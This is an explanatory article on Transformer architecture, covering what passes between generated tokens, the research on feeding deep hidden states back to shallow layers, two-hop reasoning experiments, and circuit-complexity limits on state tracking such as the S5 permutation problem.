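# Feeding hidden states from deep to shallow layers in Transformer language models

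## What passes from one generated token to the next in a Transformer?

A Transformer language model is a neural network, built as a stack of layers, that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a token, the network turns the text so far into vectors of numbers, passes these up through the layers, and uses the vector at the top to choose the token. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the lowest layer. An ordinary Transformer makes no further use of the vector at the top.

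Latent feedback changes this design by passing a state that the deep layers (those near the output) compute at one position in the text to shallower layers (those near the input) at a later position. Fan, Lavril and colleagues at Facebook AI Research built an early version (*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, 2020), but their model had to process its training text one position at a time. In 2026 several groups trained such models without this constraint. Wang, Cai and colleagues, for instance, trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens (*Full-bandwidth Transformer*). What these designs add depends on what an ordinary Transformer already carries from one token to the next, which is more than the token alone.

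### One token through the stack

Suppose a three-layer model receives the prompt "So long and thanks for", an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), and each of the five words is one token. The model first replaces every token with its embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. The original Transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), added a second vector for the position, while many later models build the position into attention. Each vector had 512 numbers in the original Transformer and has 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers.

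Each layer takes in one vector per position and returns another of the same length. The vector a layer produces at a position is called a hidden state. Below, $h_t^l$ stands for the hidden state layer $l$ produces at position $t$, and $h_t^0$ for the embedding at that position.

A layer has two main parts. The first is attention, the only part in which information moves between positions. To update position $t$, attention computes a query vector from the state at $t$, and a key vector and a value vector from the state at every position $j$ up to and including $t$:

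$$q_t = h_t^{l-1}W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j^{l-1}W_K, \qquad v_j = h_j^{l-1}W_V$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold learned weights. Each layer has its own, and a layer applies the same ones at all positions. The product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$, scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $t$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

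$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

In practice, a layer runs several such computations in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results. Another chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the effect with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the position of "it", attention may put high weights on "chicken" and "road", so the new vector for "it" contains information about both possible referents.

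The second part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so every position has a running sum that passes from layer to layer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this sum mostly represents the current token in the shallow layers and usually the next token in the deepest ones, because training pushes the top state towards predicting that token.

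After the third layer, the model multiplies the top hidden state at the last position, $h_5^3$, by an output matrix to get a score for every item in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that, with a vocabulary of only four items, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" would give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

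The model then usually samples, which means it draws one item at random according to these probabilities. Often it first divides the scores by a number called the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. The item drawn is the decoded token, which in this example is "all".

### What the next token receives

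The word "all" now occupies position 6, and its embedding enters layer 1. This layer computes a query for it and needs the keys and values for positions 1 to 5. The model computed those vectors in the previous step and kept them in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache holds one key and one value per earlier position in each layer (or several, where the layer runs several attention computations), and the model adds those for position 6 as it processes each layer.

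The output of the top layer never enters the cache, as Wang and colleagues point out. Layer 1 forms its keys and values from the embeddings, layer 2 from the outputs of layer 1, and layer 3 from the outputs of layer 2. Layer 3 is the top layer, so no layer forms keys and values from its outputs. The model used $h_5^3$ once, to calculate the probabilities for position 6, and then discarded both the state and the probabilities.

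So two channels connect position 5 with position 6. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write them in a compact form, in which $p_i$ is the list of probabilities at position $i$, $x_{i+1}$ the decoded token and $L$ the number of layers:

$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{l} \rightarrow h_j^{l+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

$$\text{decoded token:}\quad h_i^{L} \rightarrow p_i \rightarrow x_{i+1} \rightarrow h_{i+1}^{0}$$

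Attention passes whole vectors from every earlier position, but this information can only move up through the layers. Only the decoded token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and it carries at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 items. The model's weights stay fixed during generation, so they carry nothing from one token to the next.

In general, attention lets layer $l$ at position $t$ draw only on states from layers below $l$ at earlier positions. The table shows this for the three-layer model and four positions. Each cell lists the states at earlier positions that can influence the given state through attention.

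| State to compute | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | none | embedding, layers 1 and 2 at position 1 | embedding, layers 1 and 2 at positions 1–2 | embedding, layers 1 and 2 at positions 1–3 |
| Layer 2 | none | embedding and layer 1 at position 1 | embedding and layer 1 at positions 1–2 | embedding and layer 1 at positions 1–3 |
| Layer 1 | none | embedding at position 1 | embeddings at positions 1–2 | embeddings at positions 1–3 |
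| Embedding | none | none | none | none |

By the time the model starts on position 4, it has produced an embedding and three layer outputs at each of positions 1 to 3, or twelve vectors in total. Layer 1 can draw on three of them, layer 2 on six and layer 3 on nine. No layer can draw on the other three, which are the outputs of layer 3. In models with more layers, the first layer can draw on a smaller share of the vectors. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so at position 1,000 its first layer can draw on 999 embeddings but none of the 95,904 hidden states computed above them.

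The table includes indirect influence. For example, attention in layer 3 directly reads only the outputs of layer 2, but these are running sums that include the embeddings and the layer 1 outputs. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes standard attention as connecting positions only at the same depth. This is the same restriction in different words, since the keys and values "at" a layer are computed from the output of the layer below.

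Information therefore moves up one layer each time attention carries it to a later position. In a three-layer model, something that layer 1 computes at position 1 can enter layer 2 at position 2 and then layer 3, the last layer, at position 3. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models can do without written reasoning, states the general limit that information travels at most $L$ steps within one run through a model with $L$ layers. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, note that a model computes token $K+1$ from $K$ hidden vectors in each layer, one for each preceding token. A longer text thus gives the model more vectors to work with, but it does not raise the limit of $L$ steps, because each run still applies the same number of layers.

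### Why the design keeps deep states out of shallow layers

The restriction comes from training. Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which compute the hidden state at each position from the hidden state at the previous position and so must process a training text in order. Vaswani and colleagues designed the Transformer to remove this dependence. They calculated that a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to the length of the text, while an attention layer needs a constant number. Their larger model set a new record in English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on eight processors, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train the best earlier systems.

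Teacher forcing makes this possible for a text generator. In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, not from its own predictions. If it gives "all" a low probability after "So long and thanks for", training adjusts the weights to raise that probability, but the next input is "all" either way. All the inputs are therefore known in advance, and the decoded token, the only link from the top of the stack to the bottom, plays no part in training.

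The only remaining route between positions is attention, which carries information from lower layers to higher ones. The model can therefore compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, then layer 3. It packs the vectors of a whole text into one matrix, and a mask sets the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and no position can use the words it has to predict. The small three-layer model takes three rounds of work for a text of four tokens, and also for a text of 4,000. If layer 1 at each position needed the output of layer 3 at the previous position, the model would have to process the positions one at a time, which would take twelve rounds for the shorter text and 12,000 for the longer one.

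Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each true next token, and the usual test scores derive from the same quantity. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to a held-out text of $n$ tokens, scaled for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1, \ldots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gives every true token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends heavily on how a model splits text into tokens, so it suits comparisons between models with the same tokenization. Bits per byte removes the dependence on token count. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the text's length in bytes.

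Comparisons between designs also need to use the same number of training tokens (token-matched) or training operations (compute-matched) for both models. The choice matters for latent feedback, which usually requires more computation per training token. In the largest experiment by Tirosh and colleagues, the ordinary Transformer trained on 107.4 billion tokens in the token-matched comparison and 152.4 billion in the compute-matched one.

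### Prefill and decoding

A trained model generates text in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the key-value cache. This resembles training, since all the tokens are already known. The top layer's output affects what follows only at the last prompt position, where it determines the first new token.

According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), generating each new token requires one full run through the model, during which the model rereads the entire key-value cache. The size of this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). With two bytes per number and two vectors per key-value pair, every token adds four bytes multiplied by the number of layers, the number of pairs per layer and the length of each vector. A model with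 32 layers and eight pairs per layer, with vectors of length 128, therefore stores about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. Ordinary Transformers thus already carry a great deal of computed material forward, but each layer reads only the keys and values that it computed itself.

During decoding, a model can also use its own output by writing out its reasoning as text before its answer, which is called chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines this as generating intermediate tokens and conditioning on them. Each of these tokens goes back in at the first layer and passes through every layer, so the model can build on results it has already written down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on the safety value of readable reasoning, describes the written chain as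 the only way for information to flow from later layers to earlier ones.

The order of decoding does not impose this limit. Xiong and colleagues observe that every layer has finished with the previous token before layer 1 starts on a new one, because the model needs the top layer's output to choose the new token. Fan and colleagues made the same point in 2020 and explained that these states go unused because training is parallel. The restriction saves a lot of time in training but doesn't speed up decoding, since each token has to wait for the one before it anyway.

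## What is lost when only a token returns to the first layer?

Tirosh and colleagues call the decoded token a bottleneck because it is the only path from deep layers to shallower ones at later positions. They argue that models therefore have to repeat earlier work and drop continuations they might have pursued. The fact that a token is small and a hidden state is large does not by itself show how serious these losses are.

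### The size of the channel

Picking one item from a vocabulary $V$ takes at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 100,000 items, that is about 17 bits. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has a vocabulary of 50,400 items, so each token can carry at most 15.6 bits. Each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, about 4,200 times as much.

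Both figures are upper limits. A token carries the full amount only if all items are equally likely, and usually a few candidates have most of the probability. In the earlier example, the model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. On average, a draw from this distribution carries

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \approx 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

The hidden state also holds less useful information than its storage size suggests, because small changes to its numbers often don't affect what the model does next.

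### Lost information and lost access

There is a more basic problem with the comparison. In an ordinary Transformer, every hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the tokens so far:

$$h_t^l = F_l(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Training fixes the function $F_l$, so anyone with the weights and the text can recompute the state. The only thing they cannot recompute is the outcome of the random draw, which the decoded token records. In this sense, the model loses no information when it discards the top state.

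The model also does not have to recalculate everything, because the key-value cache keeps material from every layer's input, and the last layer's input differs from the top state only by what that layer adds. Wang and colleagues, who argue for latent feedback, accept this and write that computation the model does not put into words is "not erased" but "depth-frozen".

Shallower layers can never read a result that first emerges in a deeper layer, even if they contain the weights that the next step of the calculation requires. Suppose that a useful result first emerges in layer 20 of a 32-layer model. At the next position, layers 21 to 32 can read it through attention, so the model has twelve layers left in which to use it. If the result emerges in layer 30, only two layers are left, and this remains true at every later position.

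Repeating the calculation at the next position doesn't help, because the same layers would produce the result at the same depth. To produce it earlier, the model may have to store the same knowledge a second time in shallower layers. Otherwise it has to write the result out as text, so that it returns through the first layer, or it fails. For problems whose number of steps grows with the length of the text, any fixed number of layers may be too few.

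Chain of thought shows why access to intermediate results matters more than the bit count. If a model always picks the most probable token, the weights and the prompt fully determine its written reasoning, so by the strict measure that reasoning carries zero bits. It can still help because it brings intermediate results back to the first layer. Similarly, in latent feedback, a state returned to a shallow layer adds no new information about the text, but it saves the model from deriving the result again.

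### When the first fact emerges too late

Questions that require two facts in sequence can test this account. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. If the model identifies Lennon in a deep layer, but only shallower layers store the fact about his marriage, it may fail even though it can answer each half separately.

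In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated such failures in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is", since a correct answer would not require two steps. They then collected cases where the model answered both halves correctly but got the whole question wrong.

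To locate the bridge entity, they copied the hidden state at the end of "Imagine" into another prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. This produced the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually emerged in later layers, at the last word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

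In their main experiment, back-patching, Biran and colleagues recorded the hidden state in one layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the recorded state into a shallower layer at the same position. The model then completed its run as usual. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers led to the right answer.

| Model | Failed questions | Corrected by patching at the end of the first hop | Corrected by patching at the last token |
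|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

Tirosh and colleagues cite the highest figure, 66%, as evidence for the bottleneck. This figure measures what a patch can achieve when the experimenter knows the answer and picks the best pair of layers afterwards. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some of the corrections may be due to luck. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, and they expect chain of thought to work far better.

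The experiment also differs from latent feedback because the state returned to the same position rather than a later one. This resembles recurrent depth, in which a model applies the same layers several times to one token before moving to the next. The patches at the end of the first hop in Llama 2 13B worked best when they came from fairly shallow layers, so the corrected failures did not all depend on a deep state.

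### What later work found about two-hop questions

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, came closer to testing feedback between positions. They used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. In 568 such cases, Llama 2 7B gave the correct person 52.3% of the time, but in 42.4% it answered with the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother Maria. In these failures, the last position picked up information about the bridge entity only around layer 28, where few layers remained to find the spouse. This information raised the probability of "Leopold", but it raised that of "Maria" even more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the earlier explanation that the information arrives too late, since it also strengthens a competing answer.

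They then added a connection that let layer 6 read the states of deeper layers at all positions during a second run. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. Because the new connection had to learn from examples of the task, part of this gain may come from practice. A small experiment on addition avoids this problem, since all its models learned the task from scratch. A one-layer Transformer reached 83.8%, the same model with the new connection reached 93.8%, and an ordinary two-layer Transformer reached 92.5%. The model with the connection runs its single layer twice, so here returning a state helped about as much as adding a layer.

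Lateness may not be the only obstacle. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. If the second fact was one of the remaining 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned that fact. The shallow layers formed the bridge entity correctly in both cases, but the deep layers had mostly learned to turn a finished result into an output and could not use that result to look up another fact.

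Zhang and colleagues then replaced the eight layers with four that ran twice, so that the same weights processed both the original tokens and the intermediate results. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both facts were. On natural-language questions, it was 79% and 66%, respectively. This supports the idea that results from deep layers are more useful when they can return to the layers that look up facts, although here too the states returned to the same position.

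Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models work through multi-hop questions one hop at a time. They examined questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Two-hop questions followed the expected hop-by-hop order. But for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer could be read from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity could be read from the subject of the question at layer 5.6. They propose that shallow layers recall many related facts at once and that deeper layers select among them. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens a recall that was too weak, not because it gives the model more layers to complete the remaining hops.

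How a model learned its facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real. A shortage of layers alone would not predict this difference.

Newer models answer many more of these questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, and so counted any response that showed reasoning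 as wrong. There is still a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high, because the model may sometimes have reasoned without the response showing it.

A second set of questions separates facts that a model can look up in parallel from facts that it must look up in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, in 89% of cases. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, accuracy fell to 36%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. One more dependent step made the task much harder, as the access account predicts. However, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly when the question was followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, and only 46% without it. These filler tokens bring no intermediate result back to the first layer, so the lack of a downward path can't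 explain all the failures.

### What a hidden state contains beyond the next token

Sending hidden states back would be of little use if they contained only a prediction of the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much more a single state contains. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". They took the state at "in" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to make the model produce the original continuation. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model would predict "York".

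On 1,000 test positions, the best version of this method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based on token-pair counts. Simple linear predictors given only the state also beat the baseline, but by much less. The test included only positions where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly, so it was skewed towards predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model was most confident and 26% where it was least confident.

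Accuracy for these later tokens peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. Much of the information about later tokens was therefore in states that the cache preserves for the layers above. *Future Lens* shows that a state contains more information than its token does, but not that the discarded top state is the best source of that information.

Later studies suggest that this foresight is usually short. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), predictors that read the last layer during written reasoning had the correct token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, but did poorly further ahead except on tasks with a regular structure. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text, linear predictors of the token eight positions ahead did no better than guesses based on token frequency. *Internal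 Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested more flexible predictors, but the results on long-range planning were inconclusive.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a clearer case, because it depends on a word the model has not yet produced. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested whether the hidden state behind this choice also predicts the following word. In late layers, that word was among the top five predictions in up to about 90% of cases. If the model is about to write "an apple", the token "an" mainly conveys that a vowel sound follows. The next step has to predict "apple" again from the text and the cache, although a deep layer had already produced a good guess.

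### Committing to one continuation

The model also discards the alternatives to the token it samples. Suppose the next token will name the method for a mathematical proof. The table shows two sets of probabilities that could lead to the same choice.

| | "induction" | "contradiction" | "construction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close decision | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Near certainty | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
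| What the drawn token records in either case | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the draw produces "induction", the first layer receives the same embedding in both cases. The embedding doesn't show that contradiction was almost as promising, or that the model was unsure. If the model gets stuck on the proof 200 tokens later, it has to work out again which other methods were worth trying, unless it wrote them down.

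Committing to one token is fine for most text. A sentence can only continue in one way, and the model's next set of probabilities takes the chosen word into account. The earlier text also determines the discarded probabilities, so the model again loses access to them but loses no information. Keeping the alternatives helps when the model may need to return to them, or when it could make progress on several at once, as when searching for a path through a network.

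Some trace of these alternatives survives inside ordinary models. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes earlier work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that compressed versions of hidden states retained information about correct continuations that the model had not used. The same paper warns against reading too much into such signals. A state may reveal an alternative because the model worked out its consequences, but also because the state represents the general structure of the task, or because the predictor learned to reconstruct the alternative. Feeding the state back would save the model from repeating work only in the first case.

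## Which problems need computation that grows with the length of the text?

A two-hop question takes the same few steps however long the prompt is, so extra layers could solve it without feedback. Other problems need more steps as the text gets longer. For example, a reader works out where the pieces stand after a list of chess moves by updating the board once per move. A long enough list has more moves than a model has layers, though the model can still succeed if there is a shortcut. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, helps identify problems for which an ordinary Transformer has no short enough shortcut.

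### Keeping track of five objects

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines a state-tracking problem as working out the state of some part of the world after a series of updates described in a text. Its simplest example is a light switch that each update either flips or leaves alone. The order of the updates doesn't matter here, so it is enough to count the flips and check whether the number is odd or even.

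Order matters in the standard hard example, called S5. Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5, and each instruction rearranges them. The table shows the effect of three instructions.

| Instruction | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
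| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

Ball A ends in position 5. If the first two instructions trade places, it ends in position 3, so counting the swaps is not enough.

Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, and S5 is the mathematical name for the 120 rearrangements (permutations) that lead from one to another. An instruction can be any of these, not only a swap. If $s_0$ is the starting arrangement and $a_i$ the instruction at step $i$, the task is to find $s_N$, where

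$$s_i = a_i \circ s_{i-1}, \qquad s_N = a_N \circ \cdots \circ a_1 \circ s_0$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that the permutation on its left applies after the one on its right.

Merrill and colleagues point out that many practical tasks contain this problem, such as tracking coins that five people keep trading or list entries that a program keeps swapping. They prove that chess also contains it if the notation gives only the start and end squares of each move, because a fixed series of moves can produce any given permutation of five pieces. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) relates S5 to videos where the viewer must follow objects as they change places.

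### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists often study problems by asking what circuit could solve them. A circuit consists of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth therefore measures how many operations have to happen one after another.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. A highly parallel computer can solve these problems, which include the light switch problem, in a fixed number of rounds. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.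 NC1 includes every problem in TC0.

A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do the arithmetic of one layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. The proof assumes that the number of bits used for each value inside the model grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. Real models meet this condition because they typically use 16 or 32 bits.

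*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking permutations of five or more objects, as in S5, is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If the constant-depth circuits of TC0 could solve S5 at every length, they could therefore solve everything in NC1. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no Transformer of fixed depth can solve S5 for sequences of growing length. Constant-depth circuits can solve the problem for four objects or fewer, even when the order of the permutations matters.

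Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow calls this the most important complexity result of the year so far, but adds that it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

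The result also concerns only the worst case, so by itself it doesn't rule out a model that succeeds on nearly all sequences and fails on a few. *Ceiling of a Task* largely rules this out by showing, under a somewhat stronger assumption, that constant-depth circuits can barely do better than guessing on long random sequences from A5, a set of 60 of the S5 permutations that is just as hard to track.

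### How many layers are enough

The S5 task does have a shortcut, because instructions can be combined without knowing where any ball is. In the example above, the first two swaps together move the ball in position 1 to position 5, the ball in position 5 to position 3, and the ball in position 3 to position 1. Merging instructions in pairs reduces eight to four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. In general, $N$ instructions take about $\log_2 N$ rounds, so a thousand instructions need ten rounds and a million need twenty.

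*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a Transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length can recognise any regular language. A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each text once from left to right. Regular languages include the S5 problem, for which the machine needs 120 states. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for texts of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000, or about four more layers each time the length doubles.

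These lengths are achievable with ideal weights, which training may not find, and a language model also needs its layers for other work. Still, the figures show that the limit is much less severe for deep models than "cannot solve" suggests. Adding width is far less efficient than adding depth, since Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth model's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the text length.

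Tirosh and colleagues cite this work for the stricter claim that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log N$. The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ rules out only a constant number of layers, so growth slower than $\log N$ might still be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments support the stricter claim, because the depth models needed to learn hard regular languages closely followed the logarithm of the text length.

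A recurrent network needs only a constant number of layers. It applies the same update at every position, so one layer can compute the next arrangement from the previous one and the new instruction. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a simple recurrent network learned the task with a single layer, while Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. The Transformers also did worse than recurrent networks on some easier tracking problems that lie within TC0, so the theoretical limit was not their only difficulty.

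Carrying a state forward is not enough by itself, however. Merrill and colleagues also tested state-space models, which update a state $h$ at each position $i$ from the input $x_i$:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

In common versions, such as S4 and Mamba, the matrix $A_i$ either ignores the input or only rescales each number in the state separately. These models are also limited to TC0, and they failed at the task. When Merrill and colleagues let the input determine the whole matrix, one layer was enough to do it. The new model could still process a text in parallel, because matrices can be merged in pairs as swaps can. Tracking a state therefore does not always require training one position at a time, but this method works only if the updates are simple enough to merge.

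### Why the state moves up through the layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain how the depth limit arises inside the network. They consider a state that depends on the previous state and the new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Suppose the output of layer 4 at position 10 represents the current state, and the input at position 11 changes it. Layers 1 to 4 at position 11 cannot read the output of layer 4 at position 10, so the updated state can appear in layer 5 at the earliest. The next update then needs layer 6, and so on. In a 32-layer model, the state can go through 28 updates before it reaches the top layer.

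The state becomes less useful well before that point, because fewer and fewer layers can read it. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, pulls out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues connect this contradiction to an earlier study by Lepori and colleagues of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. In that model, "bank" stayed ambiguous until the deeper layers, which interpreted it as a river bank. When the model processed a later question, its shallow layers could not read this interpretation and started again from the usual association with money.

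Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often, so better training can apparently compensate for much of the problem in short texts. Another of their examples is weaker evidence for a depth limit. When a user asked Gemini 3 to think of a number, the model answered "lower" to a guess of 60 and later "higher" to a guess of 70. The earlier guesses and answers were still in the text, so the model could have avoided the contradiction by looking them up.

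They cite the ability to look things up as one reason for the success of Transformers. A recurrent network has to keep a fact in its state until it needs it, whereas attention can retrieve it from the earlier text. A Transformer can also track several independent things separately, so that a change to one does not push the others to a deeper layer. When updates can be merged, it can merge them in rounds, as with the swaps. Their argument therefore applies most strongly when each new state depends on the last one and there is no shortcut. They conclude that tracking such updates without limit requires computation that goes through the text in order, including during training.

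### Counting serial steps

Feedback can make a model's computation deeper by adding serial steps, meaning layer computations that have to happen one after another. An ordinary 16-layer Transformer processes all positions of a 100-token prompt at once, so the prompt takes 16 serial steps. If the first layer at each position has to wait for the top layer at the previous position, the same prompt takes 1,600.

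Decoding is sequential anyway, so each new token adds 16 serial steps with or without feedback. The table gives the totals for a 50-token reply. The run over the prompt produces the first token, so the reply needs 49 more runs.

| Model | Serial steps for the prompt | Serial steps per further token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 16 | 16 | 800 |
| Latent feedback in decoding only | 16 | 16 | 800 |
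| Latent feedback with two parallel passes over the prompt | 32 | 16 | 816 |
| Latent feedback at every position in order | 1,600 | 16 | 2,384 |

Two papers on latent feedback seem to disagree about whether it adds depth because they consider different kinds of tokens. Wang and colleagues count tokens that the model generates. They write that feedback brings no "added asymptotic depth" in decoding, since $T$ tokens take on the order of $T \times L$ steps in a model with $L$ layers, with or without feedback. Even in an ordinary Transformer, the path of computation gets longer with every generated token. Tirosh and colleagues write that feedback lets the depth of the computation grow with the sequence, as in a recurrent network. They have in mind tasks such as S5, in which the sequence is part of the input.

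An ordinary Transformer can pass information from deep layers back to shallow ones only through the tokens it generates, so it cannot do this within a prompt, where all the tokens are fixed in advance. A model with latent feedback gains depth on the prompt only if it also uses feedback while reading it. It gains none if it processes the prompt in a single parallel pass, and a fixed amount if it makes two or three passes, which in theoretical terms still makes it equivalent to a Transformer of fixed depth.

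The size of the channel matters little for S5, because identifying one of 120 arrangements takes $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, which fits in a single token. The ordinary Transformer fails because it cannot write down the arrangement between instructions.

### Recurrent depth adds steps within one token

Recurrent depth also lets a model do more serial computation without writing more text, but it sends states back at the same position. In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first turn the tokens into vectors $e$. A core of four layers, $R$, then runs $r$ times, and two final layers produce the probabilities. Each run of the core receives the result of the previous one together with the original vectors:

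$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, r$$

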